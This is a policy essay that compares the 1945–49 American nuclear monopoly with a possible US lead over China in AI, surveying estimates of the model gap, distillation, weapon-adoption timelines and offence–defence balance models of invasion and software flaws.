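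Soviet forces harassed the aircraft of the Berlin airlift but did not try to shoot them down. Fear of atomic attack may explain this, but fear of any war with the United States, whose industry had just helped to defeat Germany and Japan, may explain it equally well. The blockade shows that Stalin was willing to take a serious risk against a nuclear-armed opponent when he had no bomb himself. The United States chose the response least likely to start a war.

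### What Russell and von Neumann said

Some people argued that the United States should use its advantage while it lasted. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell made the case within weeks of Hiroshima in an essay, *The Bomb and Civilization*, which Convergence Analysis quotes. He expected the Soviet Union and Britain to begin building bombs before long. In the meantime, he wrote, the United States could insist that every country disarm except itself and the close allies who shared its military secrets. "If one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief", and would end in American victory. The result would be a new League of Nations under American leadership.

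Russell was describing an ultimatum backed by the threat of war, not a surprise attack. In a BBC interview in 1959 he agreed that he had favoured threatening the Soviet Union. He said he had expected it to give way, but accepted that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

The evidence for von Neumann's remark is much weaker. Branwen's version, "nuke Moscow before noon today", is a paraphrase. The usual wording, in which von Neumann asks why the United States should bomb the Russians tomorrow rather than today, comes from an obituary in *Life* magazine in February 1957. That account is second-hand and appeared after his death, so he could not confirm or deny it. The magazine dated the remark to 1950. If that date is right, the Soviet test had already ended the monopoly, and he was not proposing a way to use it. The remark is best treated as an unverified anecdote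 about his views. Russell's essay is better evidence that serious people proposed using force while only one country had the bomb.

Albert Einstein also considered preventive war and rejected it. He pointed out that no military leader had suggested the United States could force a Soviet surrender without invading Europe and Asia. Even victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and commit Americans to policing the Soviet Union for generations. Einstein wanted a world government instead, and hoped a period of armed peace might persuade the Soviet Union to join.

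### Why the United States held back

American war planners agreed with Einstein about the fighting. They assumed that Soviet armies would overrun most of continental Europe while the bombers attacked Soviet cities. One plan from 1946 listed 113 Soviet divisions and 84 from Soviet satellites, against 17 on the Allied side. The planners expected a war of three years or more. The Soviet Union could not retaliate against American cities, but it could take Paris, and the United States could not prevent this with a few dozen bombs.

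The shortage of bombs explains American restraint well up to 1948, but less well afterwards. The stockpile reached 299 in 1950 and 841 in 1952, when the Soviet arsenal was still small, and the United States still did not attack. By then a few Soviet bombs could have hit American allies, which made an attack more dangerous. But the threat to Europe and the political objections had existed all along, and they probably mattered more than the number of bombs.

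The political objections were strong. Americans wanted their soldiers home, and the army's air arm shrank from about 2.25 million people in August 1945 to 303,000 in May 1947. By December 1946 only two of its combat groups were ready to fight, compared with 218 at the end of the war. The bombers also needed foreign bases, which Britain and France were at first reluctant to host. In April 1950 NSC-68, a government review of strategy, considered and rejected preventive war. It concluded that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender.

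Washington also thought it had more time. The historian Houghton found that American intelligence, military leaders and scientists had generally agreed on 1953 as the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. Many scientists had been closer in 1945, when they estimated four or five years. The mistake reduced the pressure to act. A leader whose power is growing also has a reason to wait, even as the time left to use it runs out. The American stockpile more than tripled in 1949, so an attack would have been most effective just before the first Soviet test, but nobody in Washington knew when that would be.

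### What the monopoly was worth

The bomb contributed to Japan's surrender, although historians disagree about how much. After the war it let the United States cut its army drastically and still promise to defend Western Europe. Moody describes strategic air power as the only way the country could be strong at a price it was willing to pay. The founding of NATO in April 1949 made the promise formal. The early start also left the United States with far more bombs, bombers and factories than the Soviet Union when the monopoly ended, and it kept that advantage for years.

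These gains were valuable, but they were much smaller than Russell had imagined, and none stopped the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In this respect the period supports Branwen. The United States had four years instead of his one or two, and its rival had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but it still found no way of making its lead permanent that it was both able and willing to carry out. An American government with an AI lead over China today would face a country with hundreds of nuclear warheads.

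### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI would probably be faster to copy than the bomb was. Soviet spies obtained detailed information from the Manhattan Project, including the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors before it could use what they had stolen. Convergence Analysis points out that a trained AI model can be copied. A thief would get the finished product, though running it at scale would still take many chips.

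The two technologies also differ in their civilian value. Atomic bombs are useful only for destroying things or threatening to, so a government unwilling to do either gets little from having more. AI can produce medicines, software and economic growth, so a country could benefit from a lead without coercing anyone. This makes Branwen's option of doing nothing and growing richer more attractive than it was in 1945. It also makes an AI version of the Baruch Plan harder to negotiate, because governments would be giving up large civilian benefits as well as a weapon.

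Progress in AI is harder for rivals to see than progress on nuclear weapons was. After Hiroshima, every government knew that the bomb worked. The United States discovered the Soviet test because aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive dust, and even then some senior officials refused to believe it. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that superintelligence will probably have no equivalent of those filters. Governments may disagree for months about whether anyone has built it, and its effects could take years to spread through an economy or an army. Branwen's scenario, in which the leader shows off its AGI and China reacts immediately, assumes a shock as sudden as the one in 1945. A leader might instead keep its success secret, or a rival might panic over a breakthrough that had not happened.

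The largest difference between the nuclear monopoly and a lead in AI is that atomic bombs do not help to design better atomic bombs. American superiority grew after 1947 because the United States built more reactors, and the Soviet Union could close the gap by doing the same. If AI helps to build better AI, as Aschenbrenner expects, a lead could widen in the time the Soviet Union took to catch up. Advocates of racing can reasonably say that the 1940s do not test this, because the United States never had that kind of lead.

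## How long could an AI lead last, and what would it be worth?

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years. Most estimates of its current lead over China in AI fall between four and nine months. The estimates differ because evaluators compare different models on different tests, none of which measures military strength.

### Measuring the gap

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Over that period Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

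Much of the evidence for 2026 concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading ones are Chinese and the best closed models are American, so the gap between them is a fair guide to the national gap. Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked only at hacking and found that two Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the institute had found in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later finding of six to seven months for a newer Chinese model, also in hacking.

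| Evaluator | Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general index | 2023–2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, several benchmarks | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months (6–10 in 2025) |
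| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

A single release can make the gap seem to vanish. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. The model had beaten the best American systems on Arena at front-end coding, which means building the visible parts of websites. Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer.

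In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), government testers gave Kimi K3 harder problems. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a second test, the best American models took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. People choosing between two web pages may not notice a difference in ability that decides whether a long attack succeeds.

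Even the harder tests are very unlike war. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route open. The general index covers a much wider range of skills, but it doesn't measure how many missiles a country can build, how well its crews are trained or whether its radios work under jamming.

The gap in months also depends on whether it measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now or how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position, a distinction scaling01 draws in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Most published figures measure the first. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.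 OpenAI had taken more than eight months to get there from GPT-5, which scored 150. At that pace, Moonshot would need almost seven months to catch up with GPT-5.5, and longer if a shortage of chips slowed it down.

Public release dates probably also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's figure, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

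### Turning months into multiples

A few months can be a large difference when a technology is improving exponentially. If some measure of capability doubles every *D* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader better on that measure by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

A common measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. The horizon has recently been doubling about every four months, so the middle column of this table is closest to current conditions.

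| Lead | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 24 months | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

Anthropic thinks that tighter export controls and action against distillation might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. At the present rate of one doubling every four months, a lead of that length would amount to a factor of 8 to 64.

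A factor of 64 means that if the follower's best model can handle tasks that take a person an hour, the leader's can handle tasks that take 64 hours, or about eight working days. That would be a great advantage in writing software, but it would not give the leader 64 times as many aircraft or make its aircraft 64 times as fast.

If AI made some of the work in a weapons programme 64 times faster, the whole programme would speed up by much less, because the work that AI cannot speed up would take nearly all the remaining time. Suppose that a new missile takes ten years, with two spent on design and software and eight on tests, factories and training. If AI made only the design and software work 64 times faster, the programme would still take just over eight years. If design and software took up half of the ten years, it would take about five.

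The factor can also understate an advantage, because some tasks have a threshold below which a model is useless. If breaking into an air-defence network takes 40 hours of connected work, a model limited to one-hour tasks might never manage it, while the leader's model might do it regularly. The value of a lead therefore depends on whether the leader's model can do something important that the other can't, and a general index cannot show that.

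### Would a lead grow?

Aschenbrenner's case for racing relies on AI speeding up AI research enough to turn a small lead into a large one before the follower can respond.

Whether this feedback keeps accelerating progress depends on two opposing effects. Each doubling of capability speeds up research by a factor *s*, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which makes the next doubling harder by a factor *h*. The next doubling then takes *h*/*s* times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *s* is larger than *h* and slows down if *h* is larger, though AI still helps in that case.

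Suppose that doublings have been taking four months and that *h*/*s* falls to 0.8. The next four doublings take 4, 3.2, 2.6 and 2 months, and they keep getting shorter until something else, such as the supply of chips, slows progress. A rival following the same path six months behind starts with a disadvantage of 2.8 to 1. After a year the disadvantage is about 5.6 to 1, though the rival is still six months behind. These numbers are illustrative, and researchers disagree about the real values of *s* and *h*. A lead can therefore compound even if the gap that Epoch and the government institutes report doesn't change.

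Faster research does not necessarily mean faster results, because new ideas have to be tested on chips. A company whose AI proposes ten times as many experiments can't run them all unless it has ten times the computing power. This limits the feedback, but it also favours the United States. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in AI computing at roughly 16 to 1. (Parrack's estimate was nine to one.)

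### How followers catch up

A 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a longer lead than evaluators observe. ChinaTalk reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months and that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling would add a little over three months. At that rate, American companies could give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of their lead. The estimate for distillation is less certain because it relies on scarce evidence, such as experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model.

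Distillation takes place on a large scale. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its models to three Chinese companies, which had used over 24,000 accounts. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, points out that distillation requires no access to a model's parameters, so guarding them against theft does not prevent it. Once one Chinese developer has improved its model this way, others can distil from that model. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, found that distillation was most valuable for acquiring step-by-step reasoning, the most expensive ability to develop independently.

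About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges came from one company, MiniMax, and focused on coding by AI agents. This weakens the argument that a lead will compound. Coding is the skill that most helps AI improve AI, and according to ChinaTalk it is also where Chinese developers have copied most and come closest to American ones.

Imitation also works without distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release using limited public information. Knowing that something is possible also persuades other laboratories to put money and people into it. After OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, several competitors followed.

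American companies and officials spent much of 2026 trying to close these routes. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The Commerce Department has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the gap could grow to nine months as a result. It lists Huawei's next AI chip at 2 petaflops (quadrillions of calculations a second) and an Nvidia chip at 50. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, which limits what they can spend to catch up.

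So far, there is little evidence that feedback is widening the lead. The gap in hacking ability narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, when American companies were already using AI heavily in their own research. If the gap is now widening, the restrictions on chips and distillation explain that at least as well as feedback. Epoch's October figure is higher than the low end of the British estimate, but the two organisations used different tests, so the difference does not establish a trend.

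### From a better model to a usable weapon

An AI model is of no military use until someone builds it into a product that soldiers, sailors or intelligence officers can operate. How long this takes depends mainly on whether the product is software or hardware. The ranges below are rough estimates for a large military in peacetime, and the stages often overlap.

| Stage | Software for existing equipment | A new physical weapon | What sets the pace |
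|---|---|---|---|
| Research and design | weeks to months | 1–3 years | ideas, computing, experiments |
| Testing | days to months | 1–4 years | test ranges, repairs after failures |
| Production | almost no time | 2–5 years | factories, materials, skilled workers |
| Deployment | hours to months | 1–2 years | secure networks, bases, maintenance |
| Training | weeks to a year | 1–3 years | exercises, new tactics, commanders' trust |

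The F-35 fighter took nearly 14 years to get from its main development contract in 2001 to its first operational squadron in 2015. Governments can move faster when they are frightened. The US Navy took less than five years to get the Polaris missile from the start of the programme to its first submarine patrol in 1960. But even that programme took more than twice as long as the longest AI lead Anthropic hopes for.

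AI should shorten design the most. It can also help with testing by running simulations, and it may make some weapons cheaper to engineer. It will have less effect on the time needed to pour concrete, train a crew or find out how a sensor behaves through a winter at sea.

These delays don't cancel a lead, because the follower faces them too. If both countries need seven years to turn a new model into a new weapon, a seven-month lead in models becomes a seven-month lead in weapons. But small differences in industrial speed then matter more than the AI lead. If China could do the same work in six years, it would field the weapon five months before the United States, despite starting seven months later.

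Software is different because a government can use a new hacking tool as soon as it works, and can send better targeting software to drones it already owns. A six-month lead in software is long enough to matter for both defence and attack. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best systems can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards.

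Armed forces can still be slow to use the AI they have. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The paper also compares current uses of AI with the first electric factories, whose owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else as it was. This gives China another way to make up for weaker models, because the country with the second-best AI could gain more from it than the leader if its armed forces reorganised sooner.

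### Decisive advantage or slow diffusion?

Aschenbrenner and others who expect a small lead to become a decisive strategic advantage think that history is a poor guide to these delays. The F-35 took 14 years because people had to design it, argue about it and build it. If millions of AI systems could do the thinking and direct robots to do the building, all these stages might get shorter. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, before the last of the 12 new American missile submarines had first deployed, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at today's rate.

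This is a serious possibility, but it needs several things to happen at once. Feedback in AI research has to advance the leader faster than the follower can copy. Faster thinking has to produce faster physical experiments, and the leader has to build factories and robots, or find a route to victory that doesn't need them, before the follower's own AI reaches the same stage. The leader would also have to turn a hundred years' worth of sensing research into working sensors on the seabed. The quickest route would be a cyberattack, which doesn't require building factories, but one attack would have to disable many separate systems and keep them disabled.

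The opposite view is that military power will change over years or decades, as it did with earlier general-purpose technologies. On this view, a lead of a few months mostly gives the leader earlier access to useful tools. Experience so far fits this view better. Pruet and colleagues write that AI's enormous output has not yet changed the foundations of national power, although they allow that a new generation of models could suddenly do so. But slow diffusion up to 2026 is weak evidence about systems that can do most research and engineering on their own, because nobody has had such systems to deploy.

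*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes an essay by the political scientist James Fearon, who accepts that AGI might bring a state massive economic and conventional military advantages but argues that it still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. One of his reasons is that no state can rehearse a disarming strike. An air force can fly a new fighter thousands of times before trusting it in battle, but a government planning to destroy every Russian or Chinese nuclear weapon would have to get it right the first time. Its opponent, meanwhile, could add decoys, move its forces unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks.

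In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, which may be wrong. A rival that believes a six-month American lead will become permanent may be as frightened as if it really would.

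## What is the offence–defence balance, and why might AI shift it?

A state with an AI lead has better tools than its rival. AI could also change war when both sides have it, by making attack easier or harder in general. The *offence–defence balance* is how much an attacker must spend, or how large a force it must field, relative to the defender, to succeed. Political scientists have argued about it since the 1970s because many think war is more likely when conquest is easy.

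### Four worlds

The theory starts from the *security dilemma*, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe. A country that fears its neighbour buys tanks. The neighbour sees an army that could invade and buys tanks too, and both end up poorer and no safer. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that the severity of this problem depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. He described four possible worlds, one for each combination of these conditions.

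| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Most dangerous: arming for safety threatens others, and striking first pays | The dilemma remains, but states can protect themselves without alarming others much |
| **Preparations look different** | Aggression is tempting, but others can see it coming | Safest: states can buy defences that threaten nobody |

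Much AI belongs in the top row. A system that finds flaws in its owner's software can also find them in a rival's, and outsiders cannot easily tell whose flaws it is looking for. If AI does belong there, a lot depends on whether it favours attack.

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, listed ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war. The most obvious is that aggression takes fewer resources and succeeds more often. A peaceful state that fears attack across its weak borders may also seize land beyond them for protection, and it will resist a neighbour's small gains because they could lead to large ones. Governments also become more secretive and trust agreements less when conquest is easy.

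Easy conquest also makes surprise more valuable. Suppose a surprise attack turns a two-to-one disadvantage into a two-to-one advantage. If attackers need three times the defender's forces to conquer, the victim is still safe. If they need only one and a half times as many, the surprise attack wins the war, so both sides have a strong reason to move first.

Technology is only one influence on the balance. Oceans, mountains, defensive alliances and populations willing to fight as guerrillas all make conquest harder. Van Evera thinks conquest is almost never easier than defence, so he calls offence "dominant" when conquest is easier than usual.

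### Objections to the theory

Van Evera proposed measuring the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a country with similar resources, or how large an advantage in resources the aggressor would need for a given chance of success. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, preferred to divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has spent $10 billion and the attacker would need $30 billion, the balance is three to one. A narrower measure, the *cost-exchange ratio*, is the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. Wohlstetter made this kind of calculation when he compared cheap missiles with expensive bomber squadrons.

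Critics objected that scholars had never agreed on a definition of the offence–defence balance and that nobody could measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann replied that the critics exaggerated the difficulty. Their method assumes that both sides use their forces as well as they can, so a general's blunder does not count as a change in the balance. The resulting assessments are similar to the estimates that military planners already make. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, used indicators based on this work to assess whether drones would help Taiwan resist China. They concluded that drones could help if Taiwan can buy them at a reasonable cost, keep producing them and adapt its tactics.

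This reply works better for a particular war than for a whole era. Because of the Channel, Britain has always been harder than Germany to invade from France, whatever weapons the armies carried. AI is therefore unlikely to favour the same side in every conflict. It might help attackers break into computers but help defenders hold a coastline.

Another objection is that most weapons can both attack and defend. Van Evera himself pointed out that France needed some ability to attack Germany in 1938–39 to protect Czechoslovakia and Poland. But the theory does not depend on sorting weapons into two kinds. A technology matters if it makes conquest easier or harder overall. In the First World War, for example, railways carried both attacking and defending troops, but they favoured defenders because invaders could not use the lines ahead of them. The objection is stronger against Jervis's hope that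 states could learn each other's intentions from the weapons they buy.

Leaders also misjudge the balance. In August 1914 France and Germany both attacked, expecting offence to succeed, and spent most of the next four years in trenches. If governments make such mistakes, the real balance can hardly explain their decisions. Van Evera answered that a false belief in easy conquest creates the same dangers as easy conquest itself, and in his case studies the perceived balance had even larger effects than the actual one. This answer defends the theory but makes it harder to test, because a war that starts when defence is strong can still count as evidence for it. His argument also implies that exaggerated claims about AI weapons could be dangerous even if the weapons perform worse than claimed.

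In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) questioned the central claim that war is more likely when conquest is easy. When conquest is easy, losing a war can mean losing the whole country, so a cautious government might try harder to avoid war. Van Evera accepted the logic but found very few policymakers who had reasoned this way.

### How nuclear weapons reverse the categories

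Van Evera thought that thermonuclear weapons gave defence an overwhelming advantage. He measured the balance by how hard it is to conquer a country, and a country that can retaliate by destroying its invader's cities is very hard to conquer, even if its own cities have almost no protection against these weapons.

The usual meanings of offensive and defensive are then reversed. A submarine missile that can hit a city but not a silo is useful mainly for punishing an attack, so it supports the status quo. A missile shield over cities could also protect a state that had struck first, even though it looks purely defensive. Accurate missiles, and sensors that track submarines, more directly threaten an opponent's ability to retaliate.

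A defence's effect on nuclear stability depends largely on what it protects. Interceptors around missile silos preserve a state's ability to retaliate, while interceptors around cities weaken its rival's. The rival may not be able to tell how far a system built for one purpose could serve the other, which puts both states back in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive postures can't be distinguished.

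The same reversed logic applies to AI. Software that helps a submarine hide makes nuclear war less likely, even though it protects a weapon meant to kill civilians, while software that helps interceptors save a city could make war more likely. This reversal depends on states having secure second strikes. If one state could quickly destroy all its rival's nuclear forces, nuclear weapons would strongly favour the attacker.

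### When both sides invest more

The cost ratio often changes as both sides spend more, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. If $3 million of attack is just enough to beat $1 million of defence, $6 million may be more or less than is needed to beat $2 million.

They described conflicts with a *contest success function*, *F*(*A*, *D*), which is the success an attacker can expect if it invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. Success could mean territory captured, missiles that hit or anything else that the attacker wants. They then defined two measures of how easy an attack is. The *ratio-for-success* is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that achieves a chosen result *S*\*:

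*D* / min{*A* : *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S*\*}.

*Success-from-a-ratio* is how well the attacker does when the defender invests *R*\* times as much:

*F*(*D*/*R*\*, *D*).

If these measures rise as *D* grows, larger investments favour offence. If they fall, larger investments favour defence.

A wall along half a border is of little use because an invader can go around it, but twice as much spending might extend it along the other half. In 1940, Germany invaded France through Belgium, avoiding the fortified Maginot Line, which France had not extended along the Belgian border partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have defended itself noticeably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

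Their model of an invasion makes this precise. Suppose an attacker can strike at any of ten points. The defender doesn't know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its forces evenly. Only one unit of troops can usefully fight at each point, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. The attacker puts one unit at as many points as it can. When both sides have equal forces, this is how much of the attacking army gets through.

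| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Attacking units that break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When each side has one unit, the attacker loses 0.2 of a unit overcoming the defenders at one point, and the other 0.8 gets through. With two or three units each, the attacker can break through in several places. With five each, the defender has half a unit at every point, and the attacker loses a full unit beating it. The attacker cannot send more troops to any one point because there is no room for them.

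Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Stephen Biddle and colleagues found it in 1991 in a far more complicated model of land warfare, with several dozen parameters. Van Evera also noted that large armies help the attacker until they are large enough to cover a whole frontier. This happened on the Western Front, where neither side could go round the other's flank.

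The Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 fit the same model. Deception forced Germany to spread its troops over many possible landing sites, which let the Allies gain a large advantage at the beaches they chose. If both armies had been much larger, Germany could have defended every plausible site better, while the Allies would have had little room for extra men on beaches that were already crowded.

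### Twenty software flaws

The same thing can happen with computers. A *zero day* is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a system has *N* flaws, and each side's discoveries rise in proportion to its effort until it has found them all. If neither side's discoveries depend on the other's, the attacker can expect to hold

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

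zero days. The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the fraction that the defender has missed.

Suppose that there are 20 flaws and that each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker holds a particular flaw as a zero day if it finds the flaw and the defender doesn't, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*). The expected number is 20*p*(1 − *p*), exactly as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula when *A* and *D* both equal 20*p*. The chance of having at least one is

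1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^20.

This second formula goes slightly beyond their model, because it also assumes that finding one flaw does not affect the chance of finding another.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected zero days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 18% |

Better tools on both sides help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and then they help the defender. But the defender has to become extremely thorough before it is safe. When both sides find nine flaws in ten, the attacker is as likely to have a way in as when both find only one in ten. Larger systems are even harder to secure. If a system has 200 flaws and each side has a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, the attacker still has an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one that the defender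 missed.

The danger is smaller if an attack needs more than one flaw. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on an Iranian nuclear facility, exploited four zero days in Windows. If an attack on the 20-flaw system needed four, the attacker's chance of having enough would be about 10 per cent at a discovery rate of 0.1 or 0.9, and 77 per cent at 0.5.

Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. Two sides that use similar AI tools will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. If they found exactly the same ones, the attacker would have no zero days. But a defender who finds flaws quickly could still fall behind, because programmers keep adding new code. The model also counts a flaw as closed once the defender knows about it, although repairing a power station or a warship can take months. Equal effort is another simplification, since defenders often have source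 code that attackers lack, and attackers can choose the most neglected system.

### Why missiles are different

Garfinkel and Dafoe identified four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- A defender that fully covers a point can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- One gap is enough for the attack to achieve something, and an attack that finds none achieves nothing.

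Missile defence probably does not meet the condition that the defender can cover every point. If a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time, two out of ten missiles would get through, and 20 out of 100. Increasing missiles and interceptors in the same proportion always leads to more hits on the ship. The ship could prevent this only with a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Drones might do better, because they can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe were far from certain of this.

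If the attacker's defences and the victim's surviving missiles grow in proportion, more retaliatory missiles get through. This strengthens nuclear deterrence, whereas an advantage for offence usually reduces stability. A state that wants to escape retaliation needs better interceptors or many more of them for each missile.

### Why the middle may be worst

Most writers on the subject assume that the world gets steadily worse as attack gets easier. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that it is worst in the middle. In their model, two identical states decide how much of their income to spend on arms and then whether to attack. An attacker with arms *a* beats a defender with arms *d* with probability

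*m* × *a* / (*m* × *a* + *d*),

where a larger *m* means that attack is easier. If the two have equal arms, the attacker wins a quarter of the time when *m* is one-third, half the time when it is 1 and three-quarters of the time when it is 3.

When *m* is small, a few arms are enough to deter an attack, so keeping the peace costs little. As *m* rises, deterrence takes more arms, until states can't afford enough and war follows. Near *m* = 1, extra arms add the most to the chance of winning, so both sides spend heavily. When *m* is much larger, they spend less, because attacking first matters more than having the bigger army. Wars also get shorter as *m* rises. Bressler and colleagues assume that each operation has a 1/(*m* + 1) chance of ending in stalemate, so a war lasts an average of 11 operations when *m* is 0.1, two when it is 1 and 1.1 when it is 10.

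Napoleon's campaigns illustrate the offence–defence balance. In 1806, when geography favoured the attacker, he invaded Prussia at once with 160,000 men and took Berlin in 19 days. Before invading Russia in 1812, he spent months assembling 685,000 men for the campaign in which he suffered his heaviest losses.

The result is a U-shaped curve, with strong defence best, strong offence second and a balance near the middle worst. But the benefits of strong offence come from one state conquering the other, after which the survivor no longer needs an army. The model adds up the welfare of states, not people, and a conquered population may not share the gains. Bressler and colleagues warn that consolidation could entrench a bad government, and that many wars expected to be quick have lasted for years. Both their theory and Van Evera's imply that a shift from strong defence to the middle would be harmful.

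Nuclear weapons can make war so destructive that attacking is not worthwhile, whatever the offence–defence balance. In Bressler and colleagues' model, each state already has half of whatever is in dispute during peacetime, so victory would gain it the other half and control of the loser's territory. If a state's losses from war would exceed that gain, attacking makes no sense even when victory is certain. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and suggest that it may hold for much of the world today. Where it holds, AI-enabled weapons that favour attack would not make attacking worthwhile. They add that effective missile defences would weaken this protection.

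### AI on both sides, or only one

A second article by Garfinkel and Dafoe, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), distinguished between new kinds of force and larger quantities of existing ones. The first dreadnought battleship was a new kind of force, while the race between Britain and Germany to build more dreadnoughts was a change in quantity. The effects of new kinds of force are very hard to predict because armies discover the right tactics by trial and error. Changes in quantity are easier to analyse, and AI should cause large ones, since copying software costs little and robots may become cheap to make. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models cover only AI's effect on quantity.

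If both sides get the same AI, its effect depends on their initial capabilities and how much it improves them. A modest improvement in finding flaws could leave defenders worse off than no improvement, while a very large one might favour them. An AI lead has a different effect because it raises only one side's investment. The table compares these cases using the two models above, assuming that AI raises the discovery rate for 20 flaws from 0.1 to 0.9 and doubles a side's effective ground forces from two units to four.

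| Who has the new AI | Expected zero days | Chance of at least one | Attacking units that break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 1.8 | 85% | 1.2 |
| Attacker only | 16.2 | almost 100% | 2.4 |
| Defender only | 0.2 | 18% | 0.4 |
| Both sides | 1.8 | 85% | 0.8 |

In these examples, AI makes far more difference when only one side has it than when both do. The order of adoption also matters, because a defender who gets the tools first is much safer until the attacker catches up. Real states both attack and defend, so a leader with these tools would have about 16 ways into the follower's system, while the follower would probably have none into the leader's. No single offence–defence balance describes both directions, and Bressler and colleagues' result does not cover this case because it assumes two identical states.

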